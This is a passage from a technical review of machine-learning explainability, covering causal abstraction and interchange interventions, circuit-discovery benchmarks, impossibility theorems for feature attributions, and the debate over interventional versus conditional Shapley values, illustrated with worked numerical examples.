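Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and we insert the product from (2, 6, 1), which is 12. In the algorithm, a product of 12 and a difference of −1 mean that the numbers are 3 and 4, so the output is 7 + 3 = 10. In the network, the map converts the same product and difference back into a = 3 and b = 4, and the network also outputs 10. Every other interchange agrees too. The hypothesis gets a perfect score even though the map does all the multiplication and the network does none.

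Sutter and colleagues found the same effect in trained maps. On the task with pairs of shapes, DAS had aligned the algorithm more easily with the first layer than with later ones, but this pattern disappeared with more powerful maps. Non-linear maps also reached more than 80 per cent interchange accuracy on networks with random weights. For language models, they used indirect object identification, the name-completion task on which Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK. Their maps reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on randomly initialised models and also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

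### Restricting the map

The natural remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. This rules out the multiplication hypothesis, because no direction in the hidden layer holds the product. If we align the product with a + b, for example, the interchange above gives 8 + 3 = 11 instead of the predicted 10. Sutter and colleagues agree that a linear restriction keeps the framework from becoming trivial. But the restriction relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that networks store information in linear subspaces of their activations. They cite growing evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, which a linear analysis could miss.

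A linear map doesn't guarantee a single answer either. In the network that copies its inputs, one rotation isolates a + b, another b + c and a third a + c, so all three algorithms get perfect scores on the same layer. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that many algorithms can fit one network. Testing another layer sometimes rules out some of them. If the next layer held only a + b and c, neither b + c nor a + c could be recovered from it, and the algorithms that use those sums would fail there.

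Before this objection appeared, Geiger and colleagues had argued against building linearity into the theory. They wanted to allow any reversible decomposition and treat its usefulness as a hypothesis that experiments could refute. The theorem undermines that position if interchange accuracy is the only test, since an unrestricted map can always pass it.

A better defence draws on Sutter and colleagues' discussion of probes, small models trained to predict a concept from a network's activations. An arbitrarily powerful probe measures only whether the information is present, whereas a simple one measures how easily it can be used. By analogy, researchers could report interchange accuracy alongside the map's complexity, and run the same map on an untrained network as a control. The paper's own results suggest that complexity is informative, because simpler maps became sufficient for perfect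 accuracy as the Pythia models trained. However, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity. A claim that a network implements an algorithm therefore holds only relative to a class of maps, just as Shapley values are unique only for a given value function.

Whether one model counts as a valid abstraction of another also depends on the range of test inputs. A LessWrong post on a "small foundational puzzle for causal theories" of mechanistic interpretability describes two models whose inputs are always both 1 or both 0. One is a valid abstraction of the other on that range, but it makes a wrong prediction once the input (1, 0) is allowed. The post argues that validity on the original range is not enough, because mechanistic interpretability aims to understand the algorithm and use it to predict behaviour. This is a serious problem for language models, where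 any test set covers a tiny fraction of possible inputs.

### Combining methods in one analysis

Researchers began combining interpretability methods before they had a common theory for them. Google's announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah et al., 2018) explained that feature visualisation, which generates images that strongly activate a neuron, had shown that neurons in the image classifier GoogLeNet detect things like buttons, patches of cloth and buildings, but not how those neurons affect what the network does. The article combined feature visualisation with attribution and dimensionality reduction in interactive displays, so that users could see both what a network detects and how much it matters. It offered no formal test of whether the explanations users drew from these displays were correct.

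Anthropic's attribution graphs (2025) apply a similar combination to language models. Researchers train sparse features to stand in for the model's MLP layers. For a given prompt, they hold the attention patterns fixed and compute how much each active feature contributes directly to later features and to the output. The features don't reproduce the layers exactly, so the graph also includes error terms for the difference.

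In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph runs from features for Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. In terms of causal abstraction, the graph suggests the algorithm city → state → capital, and the replacement tests it by intervening on the middle variable.

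A circuit can be highly faithful and still merge distinct mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) applied existing discovery methods to data that combined two tasks, which the model handled in different ways, and the methods returned a single circuit. Similarly, in the iris example, averaging over flowers can hide opposite effects. The paper proposes grouping the examples by how the model seems to process them, before combining their attribution scores, and then running an existing discovery method on each group.

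Software is also an obstacle. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), discovery methods come in separate codebases with incompatible file formats, so comparing them requires new code for each combination of method, test and intervention. The toolkit handles all three in one format and works on models with billions of parameters. It also turns ordinary data sets, such as multiple-choice questions, into the paired inputs that patching requires. Researchers had been building these pairs by hand, which largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks, such as indirect object identification.

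### What shared tasks have found

Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compare methods on four tasks and five models. The benchmark has two tracks:

- Circuit localisation asks which components and connections matter most for a task. Methods submit circuits of different sizes or a score for each component, and the benchmark measures how well the circuits preserve the model's behaviour across those sizes.
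- Causal variable localisation asks where a model stores a variable of a hypothesised algorithm. The benchmark intervenes on the proposed location and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected, so this track is a direct application of causal abstraction.

Attribution methods, such as attribution patching, and methods that learn a mask over components were best at locating circuits. DAS was best at locating causal variables, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons for that task.

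The result for sparse autoencoders gives reason to doubt that learned features are better units of explanation than neurons. However, the comparison favours DAS, which trains on interchange interventions for the variable in question, the same kind of intervention the benchmark uses to score methods. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without any information about the variable. DAS is probably the better choice for a researcher who already has a hypothesis, but it can't be used to search for one because the researcher must specify the algorithm in advance. Geiger, one of the benchmark's lead authors, also led the development of DAS.

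A competition later in 2025 used the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well for finding circuits. This gives engineers a practical reason to combine methods, whether or not a theory unifies them.

Methods that used non-linear functions in training made substantial gains on causal variables, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem makes these gains hard to interpret. The non-linear methods may have found variables that a rotation misses, or their maps may be doing part of the computation that the benchmark attributes to the model. Running the same maps on models with random weights would help distinguish these explanations, because a map that scores as well on those models has learned the task by itself.

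## The case that attributions cannot answer users' questions

A loan applicant who receives an attribution may want to know whether a higher income would have changed the decision, and a radiologist may want to know whether an X-ray model reacts to a hospital's watermark. Both are asking what the model would return for a slightly different input. The axioms behind SHAP and integrated gradients concern how to divide the gap between a prediction and a baseline, not how such changes would affect the prediction. Sceptics conclude that a framework can be mathematically sound without answering users' questions.

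### One attribution, many slopes

Suppose a model has a single feature, x. Its output rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls linearly, passing through 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of x = 0, completeness requires the feature's attribution at x = 1 to be 1 − 0 = +1, so SHAP, integrated gradients and every other complete method give this value. Yet the slope at x = 1 is −2, so raising the feature would lower the output.

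Other models made of two straight lines show how little the +1 reveals:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Attribution at 1 | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 | +1 | −2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 1 | −4 | −2 |

A user who takes an attribution of +1 to mean that raising the feature raises the output is right about model C but wrong about A and B. Models A and D are identical from 0.5 upwards, but their attributions have opposite signs because the models differ at the baseline.

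### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem affects every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means only that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

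They treat the user as someone running a hypothesis test. She has two hypotheses about the model near the input, for example that raising the feature raises the output and that raising it lowers the output. She sees only the attributions and may apply any rule to them, including a random one. Two numbers measure how well her rule works:

- Specificity is the probability that she keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, taking the worst case over all models for which it is true.
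- Sensitivity is the probability that she rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true, again in the worst case.

According to the theorem, specificity and sensitivity can never add up to more than 1 for a rich enough class of models. Tossing a coin already reaches that limit, scoring one half on each, so no rule does better than guessing.

Models A and C have the same attribution, so the user rejects the first hypothesis with the same probability p for both. She is therefore right about A with probability p and right about C with probability 1 − p, and these sum to 1. For models with many features, the proof uses functions that depend on only one feature. Linearity then reduces the problem to that feature, and completeness fixes its attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some model has both.

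The theorem requires a feature that varies continuously in a neighbourhood of the input, a baseline at least partly outside that neighbourhood, and a class of models flexible enough to behave differently in the two places. If the baseline is the training data, a single example outside the neighbourhood satisfies the second condition. Neural networks with ReLU activations satisfy the third, but linear models don't. The result is more worrying than the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues, in which an explanation may fail only on distant inputs, because here it fails near the input it is meant to explain.

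The theorem does not apply to plain gradients when the changes are small enough, because the gradient is the slope itself. For model A, the gradient at x = 1 is −2, which is correct for small changes. Extrapolating from it to x = 0 predicts an output of 3, but the model returns 0.

Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case measures, so Bilodeau and colleagues also look at an average over simple models. They take f(x) = axⁿ − x, draw a from a standard normal distribution, and explain the output at x = 1. They report that the attribution and the slope have different signs more than a quarter of the time. With n = 2 and a baseline that is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31 per cent of the time. A baseline fixed at 0.8 also meets their stated conditions, but then the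 signs differ only 2 per cent of the time. The result evidently needs a further condition on the baseline, and the failure rate depends heavily on the baseline the user picks.

### Tests on eight data sets

Real networks might be better behaved than the models in a proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. Five are tables, covering wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone, and three are standard image collections. For 20 test examples per data set, they ran each network on copies in which one feature moved up or down by as much as 10 per cent of its range. This gave them the right answers to two questions:

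- Would raising the feature or lowering it do more to increase the output? A person seeking recourse against a decision needs to know this.
- Is the output unusually sensitive to the feature? This matters for finding spurious features such as the watermark.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on image data.

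Attributions fail on the first question partly because the test counts a positive attribution as evidence that raising the feature raises the output. Even for a linear model, that is wrong whenever the feature is below its baseline. In the earlier risk score, which rises by 0.2 points per year of age, a 50-year-old who is ten years below the average gets −2 for age, although getting older would raise her risk. The test doesn't divide by that distance to recover the slope, so for a linear model with a baseline at the average it would get the direction wrong about half the time. This probably helps explain why integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zero, which is the average in the rescaled tables, than with a baseline at each feature's minimum, which no value can fall below.

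The experiments are still fair evidence against the common practice of reading attributions in this way, and Bilodeau and colleagues cite published examples of it. The experiments are weaker evidence that the attributions contain no usable information.

### Asking the model directly

As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For model A, one run at x = 1.01 shows that the output falls.

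Checking that a model ignores a feature takes more runs, because the output might change only in a small part of the feature's range. The user tries random values of the feature within the chosen range and looks for any change in the output. For models whose output can't change faster than some known rate, this test is guaranteed never to report an effect that doesn't exist, and the probability that it finds a real effect approaches 1 as the number of runs grows.

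In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, a user wants to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5 per cent can move a model's output by more than 1 per cent. The example assumes that the output can't change faster than the input. About 20,000 runs of the model would find such an effect roughly 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives five runs for one pixel and about 200 million for 20 pixels. Direct queries therefore answer a narrow question very well, but this brute-force version is infeasible for searching over many features at once. The researchers acknowledge that more efficient search methods exist and that nobody has proved when they work.

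### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more broadly whether a user learns anything new about the model from an explanation. They start with all the functions the model could be, given what she already knows, and keep those that make the observed prediction. They then remove every function that would have received a different explanation.

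An explanation is informative in this sense only if the functions it leaves possible have a lower Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. If they can fit random labels as well as the original set could, the user is no closer to predicting what the model does on other data, even though the explanation has ruled some functions out.

Suppose she knows only that the model is differentiable, and the explanation gives a slope of −2 at x = 1, where the output is 1. This rules out every function with a different slope there, but a differentiable function with that slope can still take any value at 0.9 or 0.8, so the gradient is uninformative about the output at those points. If she also knows that the second derivative never exceeds 1 in absolute value, she can use the same gradient to work out that the output at 0.9 must be between 1.195 and 1.205.

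Günther and colleagues prove results of both kinds for four types of explanation. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have led to a different decision, and an anchor is a region around the input in which the prediction mostly stays the same.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions | Functions with small gradients and low curvature |
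| Counterfactual | Differentiable functions | Functions whose rate of change has a known limit |
| SHAP | Decision trees | Decision trees of small depth |
| Anchor | Decision trees | Decision trees of small depth |

Another way to restore information is to guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a region and not just at one point.

Günther and colleagues' criterion is demanding because it measures knowledge of the whole function. A correct slope at one point does not count, even if the user only cares about tiny changes to her own input. Gradients therefore fail this test, although they pass Bilodeau and colleagues' test for small changes. The criterion is also lenient, because it counts any reduction in complexity as informative, however slight. The paper's title is broader than its theorems, which cover only these four types of explanation. Günther and colleagues conjecture more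 generally that useful explanations at every point require a simple function, and they have proved a first version of this conjecture.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act establishes a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Günther and colleagues find it "hard to imagine" that local post hoc methods in their current form could satisfy it, unless the developer also discloses how simple or robust the model is, or guarantees that the explanation holds over a region of inputs. Their argument is a technical one about what explanations convey, and lawyers still disagree about what the Act requires.

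Such guarantees would have to come from the developer, whose interests may conflict with the applicant's. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues on legal, philosophical and technical grounds that this conflict makes post hoc explanations a poor way to meet legal duties to explain. A developer can choose among methods and settings, and in the sickness example, changing LIME's kernel width turned a symptom's attribution from positive to negative. Outside checks are also difficult. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers auditors who collect many decisions with their explanations and test them for consistency, and proves bounds on how many queries this takes.

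### Relevance as a matter of logic

João Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang base another objection on logic. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

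*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) argues that exact Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) works through an example of a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. The tree is equivalent to an alarm that sounds if its mute switch is off and exactly one of three sensors is active. In the example, the switch is off and no sensor is active, so the alarm is silent.

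If all three sensors are quiet, the alarm stays silent whatever the position of the switch. No smaller set guarantees this, because a single active sensor would set off the alarm while the switch is off. The three sensors are therefore the only minimal sufficient set, and the switch is irrelevant.

To find the Shapley value of the switch, treat every combination of the four features as equally likely and average the output (1 for sounding, 0 for silence) over the absent ones:

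| Sensors known to be quiet | Average output, switch unknown | Average output, switch known to be off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | +3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The switch is equally likely to come first, second, third or last in the order, so its value is the average of the four changes, about +0.17. Each sensor's value is about −0.12. The switch has the largest value in absolute terms, even though it is the only irrelevant feature.

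Marques-Silva and Huang repeated the comparison for all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, with 16 possible inputs each. One feature outranks another if its score is larger, ignoring sign.

| Conflict between Shapley values and relevance | Functions with at least one such input | Share of all predictions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score | 99.7% | 75% |
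| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.9% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all others | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The share of functions overstates how common the more serious conflicts are for a single prediction. These functions also don't resemble trained models, since the count gives an arbitrary table of zeros and ones the same weight as a simple rule. The count can't be extended to realistic models because, as *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) points out, enumerating every function becomes infeasible beyond a few features. Later work instead constructed individual counterexamples, including some with continuous outputs.

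Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two binary features. The model returns 1 if the first feature is 1. If the first feature is 0, it returns 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0. When both features are 1, the first alone guarantees the output, so the second is irrelevant. Learning the first feature's value raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 if it is learned first, and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if it is learned second. Shapley values average these two changes, which cancel, so the relevant feature gets zero, while the irrelevant one gets 0.25.

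### Changing the value function

In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang called Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". In later work they kept the Shapley formula and traced the problem to the value function. *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, from 2024, introduced several replacement value functions. Létoffé and colleagues recommend one that gives a coalition the value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. A feature then gets a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the alarm example, each sensor gets 1/3 and the switch gets 0.

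The repaired scores measure something different from the old ones and discard information that the old ones contained. They are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. They also ignore the size of any change. Fever and cough get 1/2 each for the patient with a score of 2, and they would still get 1/2 each if having both symptoms produced a score of 18. Létoffé and colleagues consider it an advantage that the method ignores the output's numerical values, because it can then handle classes that aren't naturally numerical. But a doctor couldn't use these scores to find out how much the fever contributed to the output.

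Proving that a set is sufficient can also be very hard for a complex model. Létoffé and colleagues' tool, nuSHAP, therefore lets the user check sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, which is fast but gives no guarantee about inputs outside the sample. How to compute the new scores exactly remains an open problem.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 data sets. Their measure focuses on the top few features and runs from 0 for no overlap to nearly 1 for identical rankings. The average score was 0.84 on the iris data and zero on handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation. That is too strong for the smaller data sets, even though two random rankings of the four iris features would score about 0.4. Low agreement shows only that the two tools measure different things, not which one a user should want.

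### Features unrelated to the outcome

Some users want to learn about the world rather than the model. A researcher might use attributions to find out which measurements are associated with a disease. Suppose a thermometer's reading is the patient's temperature plus an error caused by the room, and a second instrument measures that error. An accurate model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second reading gets a non-zero attribution whenever it differs from the baseline, even though it has no association with the disease.

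Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and plain gradients among the methods that attribute importance to suppressors. These attributions describe the model correctly, because it does use the second instrument. They would mislead only someone who took them as evidence that the room's effect on a thermometer is related to the disease.

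### Rankings of correlated features

When two features are strongly correlated, a model can rely on either one, and retraining may change which comes first. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers that has not yet gone through peer review, claim that no ranking of such features can have all of these properties:

- Faithful: it puts one feature above another whenever the model's own importance scores do.
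- Stable: it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- Complete: it never leaves two features tied. This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of attributions that add up.

For example, a lender might train a credit model twice and get one version that relies more on income and another that relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A stable ranking must put the same feature first for both versions, so it is unfaithful to one of them. A tie would avoid the contradiction but violate the third property.

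The proof assumes that training can produce models that rank the correlated features in opposite orders, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. Given this assumption, the conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions. They also argue that the property is unavoidable when the features are interchangeable and the training algorithm treats them alike. They acknowledge that one step in this argument, the claim that exact ties have probability zero, is informal. The claim also conflicts with their model of boosted trees, where ties are common in groups of three or more correlated features.

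Caraker and colleagues checked 305 theorems with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, starting from 16 axioms. The main impossibility result uses none of these axioms but assumes the Rashomon property. The numerical results depend on axioms, including formulas for how often boosted trees split on each feature. According to one of these results, when two features have a correlation of 0.9, the dominant one should get 5.26 times the importance of the other. In the preprint's XGBoost runs, the split ratio behind this prediction was only 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees of depth 3. Lean can confirm that the prediction follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms describe XGBoost. They call such figures order-of-magnitude predictions.

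The practical problem is real even if the numbers are rough. In their preprint, Caraker and colleagues report unstable feature rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public data sets. Their remedy is to average SHAP importance over at least 25 retrained models and report ties where the order is uncertain. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features matter for predicting default in general. But a rejected applicant doesn't need a ranking that also fits versions of the model the lender never used, because only one version made the decision. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this distinction and say that SHAP is correct for each individual model. Their account of related work is less reliable. They say that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although SHAP and integrated gradients have both.

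### Replies to the sceptics

Most of these theorems show that the method fails on some model in a large class. A trained network is not an arbitrary member of that class, and Bilodeau and colleagues accept that structure in the data or the training process could make attributions more reliable in practice than in theory. Their experiments suggest that such structure doesn't help enough on the two tasks they tested, at least when users take the attributions at face value. Anyone who relies on it in a medical or legal setting should be able to say what the structure is, because they can't tell from the attribution alone whether the model has it.

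Restricting the class of models restores some guarantees, such as recovery of a linear model's exact slopes. Some of the negative results also don't apply to shallow trees and functions with low curvature. Ruling out interactions is not enough on its own. Model A has only one feature, so it has no interactions, yet its attribution of +1 doesn't show that its output is falling. This is consistent with Bordt and von Luxburg's proof that Shapley values recover the curves of an additive model, because recovering a curve takes attributions at many inputs. Model A's attribution is 1.2 at x = 0.9 and 1 at x = 1, and comparing the two reveals the fall. An applicant who gets only one explanation can't make that comparison, though an analyst with access to the model can easily plot many such values.

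The most convincing reply is that attributions may serve a different purpose from the one in the theorem. For model A, +1 correctly measures how far the output lies above the baseline. In the alarm example, the switch gets a positive score because turning it off makes the alarm more likely than average, and the sensors get negative scores because their silence makes it less likely. These scores sensibly describe how this case compares with the average one. Marques-Silva and Huang reject any defence based on the signs, because the switch plays no part in keeping this alarm silent. They are right if the user wants to know what guarantees the silence, but SHAP was never meant to identify that.

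This reply holds only for users who want to know what the method measures. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues treated a Shapley value near zero as a sign that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how much a treatment changes survival. But large effects that cancel can also produce a value near zero, as they do for the relevant feature in the two-feature example. Researchers can find out what happens without a rule by dropping it and recomputing the hazard ratio.

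## What it should mean for a feature to be absent

A model needs a value for every input, so a feature can't be dropped from it. Shapley values therefore depend on what replaces the absent features.

### One prediction under three definitions

Sarpong and Commey list three common value functions. In symbols, with x_S for the actual values of the features in coalition S, they are:

- **Single baseline:** v(S) = f(x_S, r), where r holds the absent features' values in one fixed reference input.
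- **Interventional:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, Z)], where Z comes from the absent features' own distribution.
- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, Z) | x_S], where Z comes only from cases that share the values of the present features.

Take the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which does not depend on x₂. Both features are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The input is (1, 1).

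| Features present | Single baseline of (0, 0) | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.55 and 0.45 |

The definitions give different values only when x₂ is present alone. Among cases with x₂ = 1, x₁ averages 0.9, so the conditional value function returns 0.9. The Shapley value of x₂ is then (0.9 − 0)/2 + (1 − 1)/2 = 0.45, so x₂ gets almost half the credit even though the model never uses it.

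The conditional version can also reverse the sign of the attribution for a feature that the model does use. At the input (0.2, 1), the output is 0.2 above average, and the interventional value of x₁ is 0.2. Its conditional value is 0.2/2 + (0.2 − 0.9)/2 = −0.25, because 0.2 is below 0.9, the average when x₂ = 1.

### A unique formula with many results

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that these differences make the uniqueness theorem meaningless as a reason to trust any particular set of values. One of their examples has two yes-or-no features that are always equal, each being 1 half the time, and a model that multiplies them. For the input (1, 1), the attributions depend on where the absent features come from:

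| Source of the absent features | Output with no features present | Each feature's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each feature's own distribution, drawn separately | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| The features' joint distribution | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Their distribution given the present features | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The methods in the second and third rows are both interventional, but they can still disagree because Quantitative Input Influence draws each absent feature's value separately, while Kernel SHAP copies all of them from one training example. Attributions also depend on the scale of the output. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) shows that the sign of a feature's attribution can differ between log odds and probabilities.

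Sundararajan and Najmi trace the problem to the axioms, which constrain the value function and not the model. Under one axiom, any feature that never changes the value function gets an attribution of zero. In the worked example, x₂ never changes the model's output but changes the conditional value function, so it can get an attribution of 0.45 without violating the axiom.

In another example, the model is 100x + y and three inputs, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), are equally common. When x is 1, raising y from 0 to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, yet the conditional attribution of y falls from about +16 to about −8. This happens because y is 0 only when x is 1 in these data, so y = 0 implies a high output.

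As a remedy, Sundararajan and Najmi state the axioms as properties of the model itself. They prove that only the single-baseline Shapley value satisfies all of their axioms, which include zero credit for features the model doesn't use and attributions that don't depend on the units of measurement. The user still has to choose the baseline, but Sundararajan and Najmi consider this flexibility useful. For example, comparing a rejected loan applicant with someone of the same age gives age no credit, so the explanation covers only what she could change. Where no baseline stands out, they suggest averaging over many, which gives the interventional version.

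### The causal argument for interventional values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version by distinguishing a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the algorithm. These inputs cause the output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world. Setting one input doesn't change the others, however strongly the corresponding characteristics are correlated among real people. We should therefore draw the remaining inputs from their joint distribution, without conditioning on the ones we set.

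On this view, Lundberg and Lee's independence assumption gives the right quantity, although they meant it only to approximate the conditional expectation. Janzing and colleagues warn that estimating it more accurately would make SHAP worse.

Janzing and colleagues also answer one of Sundararajan and Najmi's objections. In the model x₁ + x₂, two features with the same value can get different attributions if their averages differ, which looks like a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find this reasonable because the feature further from its average does more to move the output away from the average output.

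The argument is convincing if the goal is to learn what the algorithm does with its inputs, but it doesn't show that every user has that goal.

### The case for staying near real data

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, instead require v(S) to resemble the prediction when we know only the features in S. The conditional expectation is the natural choice because it minimizes the expected squared error. They note that features in real data are rarely independent, and extend Kernel SHAP to estimate the conditional distribution.

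In a simulation with three Gaussian features and a linear model, ordinary Kernel SHAP was less accurate than all of the proposed alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Accuracy here meant closeness to the exact conditional values, so the simulation shows that Kernel SHAP estimates conditional values poorly, but it can't show that they are the right target.

In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) object to the inputs that the interventional version creates. In census data, it can combine "never married" from one person with "husband" from another. No such person appears in the training data, so nothing constrained the model's output for such an input.

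Suppose, as an extreme case, that x₁ and x₂ are equal in every real case. The models x₁, x₂ and 10x₁ − 9x₂ then make the same prediction for everyone. If both features average zero, the models' interventional values at (1, 1) are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −9), while the conditional values are (0.5, 0.5) for all three. The interventional values correctly describe three different formulas, and the difference would matter if x₁ and x₂ ever took different values. But it can mislead someone concerned only with real cases, because it comes entirely from inputs that don't occur.

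A practical weakness of conditional values is that they have to be estimated. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with data on 442 diabetes patients and a linear model that uses three of the ten features. The simplest estimate averages the model's output over patients who match the patient being explained on the present features. If every measurement is unique to one patient, that patient is the only match, and whichever feature comes first in an ordering gets all the credit. Averaging over orderings then gives all ten features the same attribution, including the seven the model ignores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this.

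Counting near matches eases the problem, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be to count. One estimator from Aas and colleagues weights training examples by their closeness to the input. As the range of this weighting grows, the weights become more equal and the estimate approaches ordinary Kernel SHAP. The choice of range can therefore move the result from the conditional value function to the interventional one.

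### Explaining the model or explaining the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) proposes that the choice between interventional and conditional values should depend on the application. Interventional values are true to the model because they credit only the features it uses, while conditional values are true to the data because they spread credit over correlated features that carry the same information.

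They measured the effect of the choice on real data:

- **Health survey:** They trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using records for 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index got an interventional value of zero. Its conditional value was not zero, and including it lowered the relative importance of the other features.
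- **Loans:** For each applicant in a set of peer-to-peer loans, they ranked the features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking.
- **Genes:** They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. For a sparse linear model, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking did.

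The loan result nearly follows from the definitions. In a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is exactly how much the log odds change when the feature is reset to its average. The experiment confirms that interventional values predict the effect of editing one input at a time, but a real applicant who changes her income may also change her savings and debts.

The gene result is more informative, because neither definition guarantees it. A sparse model tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so interventional values miss a causal gene whenever the model kept a different one. But Chen and colleagues got similar results by computing interventional values for an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting that model took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours.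 For linear models, a researcher interested in the data may do better to change the model than the value function.

Frye and colleagues found a similar pattern in a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. In the interventional version, marital status mattered more than relationship, which records whether someone is, for example, a husband. In the conditional version, the two were equally important, because each almost determines the other.

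Researchers still compute both versions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) runs its fairness test, the Equal Treatment Inspector, with each version on four prediction tasks from US census data.

### Kumar and colleagues' dilemma

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. The interventional version tests the model on inputs outside the data. In their example, a model has the features x₁, x₂ and their product. If the product is filled in from another case, it will almost always differ from x₁ times x₂.

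The conditional version avoids this, but its results depend on which features the analyst includes. Suppose we add an exact copy of x₂ to the worked case. The model still returns x₁ and the prediction is still 1, but the attributions change from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.4 for x₁ and 0.3 for each copy. With nine copies, x₁ would get only 0.19, although it is the only feature the model reads. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different figures for a sensitive feature if only one of them included a perfect proxy for it.

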